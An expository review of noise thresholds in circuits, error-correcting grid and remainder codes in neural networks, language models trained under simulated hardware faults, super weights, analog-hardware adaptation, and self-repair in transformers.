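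*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains Evans and Schulman's information-based argument for the upper limit on gate error in circuits. A gate that errs with probability e passes on at most a share (1 − 2e)² of the information that its intended output carries about an input bit. A gate with k inputs can combine information from at most k paths. If k(1 − 2e)² is 1 or less, the extra paths can't make up for the loss. Below the limit, reliable circuits built from noisy gates still need more steps than circuits built from perfect ones. With three-input gates and e = 1%, the minimum number of steps for functions of many inputs rises by about 4%.

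The tolerable error rate also depends on which gates are faulty. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* lists a case with noisy AND gates and perfect XOR gates, where the tolerable error rate is at least 1/6.

The 2018 paper proves its limit for asymmetric noise only for formulas and leaves the circuit case as a conjecture. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) studies gates with three possible values instead of two. Two-input gates that use the third value to signal an error can compute Boolean functions at error rates up to 1/6 (about 16.7%), compared with 8.9% for ordinary two-valued gates. A signalled error is similar to an erasure, which explains part of the gain.

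### Noise that shifts every value

Unlike gates, neurons output numbers, and they can fail in two ways. The first is synaptic failure, in which a connection transmits nothing and the receiving neuron gets a zero. Repetition handles this well. If three copies of a value arrive as 0.8, 0.8 and 0, their median is still 0.8. Zlokapa and colleagues compute the median with four ReLU neurons, which can also fail. In their simulations, this construction had a threshold of about 3.7%.

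The second kind of error is analog noise, which shifts every output by a small random amount. If the copies arrive as 0.79, 0.83 and 0.74, none of them is right, and neither is the median. Averaging helps, but slowly. If the errors of N copies are independent and have standard deviation s, the variance of their average is N × s²/N², or s²/N, so the standard deviation is

s / √N

Reducing the noise from 0.5 to 0.005 takes 10,000 copies, and reducing it to 0.0005 takes a million. But for a bit that is wrong 1% of the time, every two copies added to a vote with a reliable counter cut the vote's error rate by a factor of at least 25.

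Von Neumann found the same problem when he considered using the share of active wires in a bundle to represent a number between 0 and 1. Even with 20,000 wires, each operation would add an error of about 1%. He suggested allowing only certain values and adding a restoring step that moves each result towards the nearest one. This removes small shifts, so only a large shift causes an error.

Rounding each input to one of two permitted values turns analog noise into ordinary bit errors. Zlokapa and colleagues calculate that NAND gates with signals of −1 and +1 tolerate noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.74 if they round their inputs, and up to 0.34 if they don't. Boolean formulas therefore don't strictly require a stronger code than repetition, but a neuron that has to represent one of many values needs a more efficient code.

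### A code made of remainders

Zlokapa and colleagues (*Physical Review E*, 2024) take their code from grid cells, neurons in the brains of mammals that help track an animal's location. Each grid cell fires at regularly spaced places, so its activity gives the location only up to a multiple of the spacing. Groups of cells with different spacings together determine the location.

Remainders work the same way. Each number from 0 to 14 can be represented by its remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7, which are called the moduli. The number 8 becomes (2, 3, 1). The first two remainders are enough to identify any of the fifteen numbers, so the third is redundant. Suppose an error changes the first remainder to 1, giving (1, 3, 1). The first two remainders now identify 13, but 13 leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 7, not 1, so at least one remainder must be wrong.

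We can't tell which of the three remainders (1, 3, 1) is wrong, because the codewords for 8, 13 and 1 each differ from them in one place. If we add a fourth remainder, modulo 11, the number 8 becomes (2, 3, 1, 8), and any two numbers from 0 to 14 differ in at least three remainders. The nearest codeword is then the correct one after any single error.

The code also allows addition without decoding. The number 4 is (1, 4, 4). Adding this to (2, 3, 1) and taking remainders again gives (0, 2, 5), which is 12.

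The grid code replaces each remainder with a phase, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far through a cycle the value is. The encoder turns a value x into one phase for each modulus λ:

φ = g(x)/λ, keeping only the part after the decimal point

For storing a value, g(x) is just x, so 8 has the phases 2/3, 3/5 and 1/7. The decoder gives each permitted value x a score by adding up

cos(2π(x/λ − φ))

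over all the moduli, and picks the value with the highest score. Suppose noise changes the phases of 8 from 0.67, 0.60 and 0.14 to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.10. All three are wrong, but 8 still has the highest score, 2.83 out of a possible 3. The runner-up, 14, has 2.31.

This margin is small because the example has only three moduli and its permitted values are close together. Zlokapa and colleagues space the permitted values much further apart than the moduli, so that the phases of a wrong value are practically unrelated to those of the right one, and its cosines tend to cancel out. The score of the right value then grows in proportion to the number of moduli M, while random fluctuations grow only with √M. For a failure probability of δ, the decoder needs about

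M ≈ e^(aσ²) × (1 + 2σ²) × log(1/δ)

moduli, where e is now the base of natural logarithms, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and a is a constant that doesn't depend on it. Greater reliability is therefore cheap, but the cost rises steeply with the noise.

### A neuron built from noisy neurons

Zlokapa and colleagues replace each neuron of the intended network with a group of noisy neurons, which they call a logical neuron. The logical neuron first adds up the phases of its inputs, each multiplied by a whole-number weight. A decoder then computes a score for each possible value, and the neuron for the highest-scoring value fires. The encoder converts this value back into phases using the function g, which performs the computation.

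For an AND gate, for example, each input bit has the value 0 or A, so their sum is 0, A or 2A. The encoder produces the phases of A if the sum is 2A, and those of 0 otherwise. An OR gate produces A when the sum is A or 2A, and an XOR gate produces A only when the sum is A. If the right decoder neuron fires, the noise from earlier steps disappears, leaving only the noise from the new encoding.

Their theorem assumes that independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² affects every neuron's output, that each synapse fails independently with probability p, and that each neuron has a limited number of synapses. If σ and p are below certain positive thresholds, faulty neurons can simulate a Boolean formula of N gates with a probability of error of at most δ, using

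O(N × log(N/δ))

neurons. The grid code can't reliably correct synaptic failures, so the construction has a second layer. It builds NAND gates from logical neurons and combines them using Evans and Pippenger's method for noisy gates, which works as long as each neural NAND gate fails less than about 8.9% of the time.

Zlokapa and colleagues tested the formula for M by simulating a network that multiplies two 2-bit numbers with six AND gates and two XOR gates. The number of neurons needed for a given error rate grew as predicted. The simulation included Gaussian noise and no synaptic failures, so it supports the analysis of the grid code but doesn't test the complete theorem.

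### Comparison with biological noise

The brain has only about ten different grid spacings, too few to tolerate realistic noise if each occurred only once. But each occurs in roughly 1,000 to 10,000 copies, and averaging them lowers the noise before decoding. Repetition works well here because it only has to bring the noise below the threshold at which the grid code can correct the remaining errors.

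With ten moduli and 3,000 repetitions, Zlokapa and colleagues estimate that the neural NAND gate tolerates noise up to σ ≈ 1.4 and synaptic failure rates up to p ≈ 0.7. Their estimates for real neurons are lower, about 0.5 for both. The tolerated failure rate is much higher than the median construction's 3.7% threshold because that construction uses groups of three, in which two failures are enough to lose the value. With 3,000 copies and a failure rate of 0.7, about 900 still get through, and the network can scale up the average to compensate for the missing ones.

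These figures are lower bounds on what a network could tolerate, since a better construction might tolerate more, but they hold only if the noise is independent. Since the tolerable noise grows with the square root of the number of copies, tolerating σ = 0.5 requires roughly 380 independent copies, ignoring synaptic failures. If the noise in any two copies had a correlation of 0.01, 3,000 copies would reduce noise only as much as 97 independent ones, by the same formula as for correlated votes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that real grid cells are below the threshold, and Zlokapa and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether the brain computes in this way.

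Von Neumann also called his own model's assumption of a constant error rate unrealistic, because a component's failures may depend on its inputs, history and surroundings, and may vary between components.

### Protecting a computation that someone has specified

Zlokapa and colleagues chose their network's weights to carry out a known formula rather than training it on data. They also analyse networks with ReLU functions and random, normally distributed weights. These are closer to ordinary neural networks, but the analysis leaves out synaptic failures. Neither result shows that training would produce a fault-tolerant network, which is a separate question from whether one can exist.

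A trained network can in principle be converted into a Boolean formula, since a digital computer already runs it as operations on bits, but the formula could be enormous. Each neuron's output usually goes to many others. A formula can use each output only once, so the conversion has to duplicate everything that leads up to a shared output. If every output goes to two places, ten layers can require 1,024 copies of the first part. A construction for circuits would avoid this duplication.

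Even a perfect conversion to a fault-tolerant network would preserve the original network's learned mistakes, just as checksums preserve errors already in the data. If training has taught a network OR instead of XOR, the fault-tolerant version will return 1 when both inputs are 1, and adding neurons will only make it return this wrong answer more reliably.

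## Training networks to work through hardware faults

Zlokapa and colleagues calculated the weights of their fault-tolerant network. McCourt and colleagues tested whether training can produce fault tolerance instead. They trained language models under the same kind of random faults that would later occur in use, and called the results fault-hardened models. The experiments used 40,000 GPU-hours on reliable chips that simulated faulty ones.

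Chip designers accept faults to save energy. The energy needed to switch a logic gate grows with the square of the voltage, so halving a chip's voltage cuts the energy per switch to a quarter, but the chip then makes mistakes.

### Turning arithmetic errors into missing terms

The simulated chip breaks each matrix product into dot products, which multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. It also does each calculation on remainders, as in the remainder code of the previous section, and compares the two after every four multiplications. For example, the products 3 × 5, 2 × 4, 6 × 1 and 1 × 7 add up to 36. Their remainders modulo 7 are 1, 1, 6 and 0, which add up to 8. Both 36 and 8 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so the check passes. If a flipped bit turns 36 into 52, the remainder is 3 and the check fails. The chip then discards all four products and continues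 from the total it had before them.

The size of a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so detecting errors with a short remainder adds little overhead. McCourt and colleagues estimate that carrying a 3-bit remainder adds a few percent for 12-bit numbers. Working out the correct value from remainders could take more work than the multiplications, so the chip only detects errors and the model corrects for them.

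The simulation assumes that the check catches every error. A check modulo 7 catches any single flipped bit in the sum, because no power of two is a multiple of 7. But if several bits flip, the error can be a multiple of 7, which the check misses, and the models were never trained on such errors.

### Faults in almost every calculation

McCourt and colleagues trained models similar to Meta's Llama 2 in sixteen sizes, from 7.9 million to 930 million weights, on text from the web. They used seventeen fault rates p from 0 to 0.2, where p is the chance that a block of four matrix entries drops out. Even a low rate affects most calculations. In a network of width 512, a typical dot product has 128 blocks, so at p = 0.01 the chance that none of them drops out is only 28%.

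The program drew new faults for every passage of text, so a model couldn't learn to avoid particular broken parts. Within a passage, the faults stayed the same from word to word, whereas a real chip's random errors would change.

The faults affected only the matrix products in the attention and feed-forward layers, which make up more than 99% of the arithmetic in large models. Normalisation, activation functions and the output layer ran without faults. These exemptions still matter, because Chai and colleagues had found the output layer to be especially vulnerable in the smallest Qwen3 model.

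### Useful capacity

To measure how much capacity a model loses to faults, McCourt and colleagues compare its size with that of a fault-free model that predicts text equally well. If the fault-hardened model has N weights and the equivalent fault-free model has η, the useful capacity is η/N. For example, a fault-hardened model with 100 million weights that predicts text as well as a fault-free model with 60 million has a useful capacity of 60%.

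The comparison relies on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's loss falls with its size and the amount of training data. Here the loss is the sum of three terms: a floor E that no model can get below, a term for limited size and a term for limited data. The size term is

exp(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²), where n = ln(N / 40 million)

In the standard law, α₂ is zero, and every doubling of the model's size shrinks this term by the same percentage. With α₁ = 0.3, for example, each doubling multiplies the term by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81. Under faults, α₁ was smaller but α₂ was above zero. Doubling the size of a small model therefore helped less than it would without faults, but each further doubling helped more than the last.

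With unlimited data and the same floor, setting the losses of the two models equal gives

ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²

where c₁ = 1 − α₁(p)/α₁(0), c₂ = α₂(p)/α₁(0), and c₀ sets the capacity lost at 40 million weights. This is a parabola, which falls until n = c₁/(2c₂) and then rises. The values below use invented coefficients (c₀ = 0.5, c₁ = 0.1, c₂ = 1/30) to show the shape.

| Weights | Useful capacity |
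|---|---|
| 40 million | 61% |
| 180 million | 56% |
| 800 million | 61% |
| 6 billion | 85% |
| 16 billion | 110% |

The measured curves also fell and then recovered. The standard law, without α₂, fitted the results under faults badly. The recovery also appeared in the individual results once McCourt and colleagues subtracted the data term, so it doesn't depend on their choice of a parabola. But the last row of the table shows that a parabola can't describe models of every size, since it eventually predicts that a faulty chip will do better than a perfect one. Their full formula includes another term to prevent this, but that term was too small to measure in these experiments.

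At low fault rates, α₂ rose as α₁ fell. At high rates, α₂ levelled off while α₁ kept falling, which suggests the models could compensate for more severe faults only up to a point.

Fault-hardened models also need more training data, and the extra amount grows with the scale of training. If the loss from limited data falls 10% more slowly on a logarithmic scale under faults, every tenfold increase in training data raises the ratio of data needed with faults to data needed without them by about 26%.

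Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much energy it saves. A model with a useful capacity of 50% needs twice as many weights, so its chip has to use less than half the energy per operation to save energy overall. If only the voltage differs, it has to be below about 71% of normal. McCourt and colleagues suggest that future hardware could save far more, but their experiments didn't measure the energy use of a real chip.

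### Models trained without faults

McCourt and colleagues trained models with 50 million weights on eight amounts of data, the largest about a hundred times the smallest. On perfect hardware, more data made the models better. When they added faults only after training, the benefit of extra data shrank, and at high enough fault rates the models trained on more data could do worse than those trained on less.

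Faults made predictions less decisive. A language model gives each possible next token a score a, and makes its probability proportional to e^(a/τ), where τ is called the temperature. If two candidates have scores that differ by 2, the leading one has a probability of 88% at τ = 1 and 73% at τ = 2. Faults acted like a rise in τ, which rescaling the scores would fix, but they also scrambled the scores in ways that no rescaling could undo. Models trained without faults lost capacity to this scrambling as soon as the fault rate rose above zero, while models trained with faults lost almost none until the rate exceeded the one used in training.

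These measurements average predictions over 1,000 random sets of faults, but a user gets a prediction made with only one set. If different faults led to confident but conflicting predictions, the average would look uncertain, so some of the apparent rise in temperature may be disagreement between runs.

### Single weights that can ruin a model

This fragility may arise because some models depend heavily on a few weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues set individual weights to zero in several open models (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, 2024). In Llama-7B, zeroing one particular weight out of about seven billion had a larger effect than zeroing 7,000 of the largest other weights.

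| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |

Yu and colleagues found at most six such super weights in any model. They are usually in an early layer, where they produce one extremely large value that the network's skip connections carry through all the later layers. Without the super weight, the model tends to predict common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the large value alone recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also act in other ways.

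Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test and confirmed the collapse in five models, using the published locations of the weights. In five others, where they located the weights by size alone, removing the largest had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But Yu and colleagues, who locate a super weight by the sudden jump in values it causes, had already found that it need not be the largest, so the second result shows only that size is a poor way to find super weights.

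Mixture-of-experts models show a similar pattern. They contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial to several open models of this kind.

McCourt and colleagues suggest that super weights may explain the collapse under faults, and cite evidence that extreme values become more common as training continues. It is unclear how much of the collapse super weights explain. A chip with p = 1% would drop the block containing Llama-7B's super weight in one pass out of a hundred. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so each such pass would add about 5.4 to the loss, or about 0.05 when averaged over all passes. If the measured damage is much greater than that, most of it must come from other blocks. Running the few super weights on reliable hardware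 would show how much of the damage remains. If this worked, it would also be a remedy that needs little reliable hardware.

Training can also repair this kind of damage after it happens. *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from the small model OLMo-1B, then training a small patch that recovered around 93% of the lost performance. The patch spread the missing weight's function over other weights rather than recreating the weight. This was a single permanent defect, whereas the faults in McCourt and colleagues' experiments kept changing.

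### Do the models learn an efficient code?

McCourt and colleagues infer that fault-hardened models learn something like what coding theory calls a "good" code. Such a code can correct a fixed share of errors at any length without increasing the share of its symbols that are redundant. Repetition lacks this property because keeping all N values correct takes more copies of each as N grows. McCourt and colleagues argue that useful capacity would have fallen steadily towards zero if the models relied on repetition, but it recovered.

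This argument holds only if every value has to be right, because otherwise repetition doesn't need ever more copies. A language model's loss is an average over many words and can tolerate some wrong values, so three copies of everything could keep useful capacity near one third at any size. That wouldn't explain a rise in the fraction, but wider layers might. If most of the terms in a dot product have the same sign, random omissions disturb a long sum proportionally less than a short one, and larger models have longer sums. McCourt and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they haven't identified a code inside any of their models, though they have published the weights so that others can look for one.

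The estimates are also weakest for the largest models. McCourt and colleagues trained the ten smaller sizes on up to 320 tokens per weight, but the six largest on at most 20. Their estimate of how the large models would perform with unlimited data therefore depends partly on how the small ones improved.

The loss floor E matters even more as N grows. McCourt and colleagues fixed it at 1.55 for every fault rate because they could not measure it with such small models. Changing this shared value did not meaningfully change most of the fitted coefficients. But if faults raise the floor even slightly, a fault-free model of some finite size will outperform every faulty model, however large. The equivalent size η then stops growing, and η/N shrinks towards zero as N increases. The experiments could not have detected a small rise, because the loss from limited size was never less than about half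 the floor.

McCourt and colleagues conjecture that if the fault rate is below some positive threshold, the useful share of a model's capacity stays above a fixed positive value, however large the model and its training set become. The threshold theorems allow the overhead to grow slowly with size, so this result would be stronger in that respect, but it would also be weaker because it concerns only the average loss and assumes that part of the hardware is perfect.

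Testing the conjecture at commercial scale would mean training models with around 100 billion weights. McCourt and colleagues estimate that this would take 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or about 100 million GPU-hours, 2,500 times the compute they used. They suggest first training on simple datasets, where small models can get close to the loss floor. If fault tolerance disappeared in those models, the large experiment would be hard to justify.

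### Adapting existing models to analog chips

Other researchers have adapted already trained models to another kind of unreliable hardware, analog in-memory computing chips. These chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device and multiply by passing signals through it. This avoids moving weights between memory and processor, but it adds noise to the results and limits the precision of the inputs and outputs. The errors are mostly small shifts in many values, unlike McCourt and colleagues' dropped blocks.

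In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further to prepare them for these conditions. Their versions of Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, and Llama-3.2-1B performed about as well under analog noise as ordinary versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs did on digital hardware. Those ordinary versions had already lost some precision, so the comparison doesn't show that the adapted models match the originals. The adapted models also gained more from extra computation during use than models trained for 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs did.

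These experiments show that training for hardware noise works in larger models than those McCourt and colleagues trained, but they do not show whether it gets easier or harder as models grow. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier analog work on large models covered only those with about one to three billion weights, far fewer than mixture-of-experts models usually have.

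Retraining a whole model takes a lot of computation. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) keep the original weights fixed on the analog chip and use low-rank adaptation to train only a small addition to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the addition can be the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

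The training itself also runs on analog devices, which can hold only a limited number of values. If a device can change only in steps of 0.01, an update of 0.002 would be lost. Li and colleagues therefore add up small updates and change the device once the total is large enough, which in this example takes five updates of 0.002. They also reshape the inputs to reduce noise in the multiplications, and this improved training under noise on Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B.

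### When later layers make up for a missing one

Models trained without faults can compensate for some kinds of damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with seven billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for unrelated prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's top-scoring answer. In one example, replacing the output of layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more.

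For layers in the middle of the network, such changes restored about 70% of the lost score on average. Part of this recovery came from later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score but now lowered it less. On average, the repair was never complete. Earlier researchers had attributed this effect to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

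Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and tested the models on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in several model families, but it was erratic. When the same head was removed, the network could make up almost all of the loss for one token and none of it for the next, and sometimes the score rose above its original value.

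Some of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Suppose the right token's score is 5, of which 0.5 comes from the head. If removing the head makes the sum of all contributions smaller, normalisation scales up what is left. With a 2% increase, the remaining 4.5 becomes 4.59, so the score falls by 0.41 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the network has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution across many layers, but treat this as a rough guide.

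Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components add. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. This looks like a 70% repair even though no component has detected or corrected an error.

Self-repair therefore offers weak protection. These experiments damaged one component at a time, while a faulty chip disturbs nearly all of them at once. McGrath and colleagues also found that later layers didn't make up for the large effects of removing early layers, where Yu and colleagues found most super weights.

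In theory, learning might favour error correction even without hardware faults. *Simple versus Short* considers a learner that weighs possible programs, including ones whose instructions are sometimes misread. Suppose a program's output may be wrong at most once in 10,000 runs. If one misreading is enough to spoil the output, misreadings must be about that rare, but if it takes two, they can happen about once in a hundred times. More versions of the program that tolerates one misreading therefore fit the data, so Bayesian learning gives that program more weight.

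It isn't known whether neural network training has the same preference. The post cites heads that take over from missing ones as possible evidence, but the side effects Rushing and Nanda describe weaken this evidence. McCourt and colleagues' results point the other way, since more training data could make models trained without faults less able to cope with dropped blocks.
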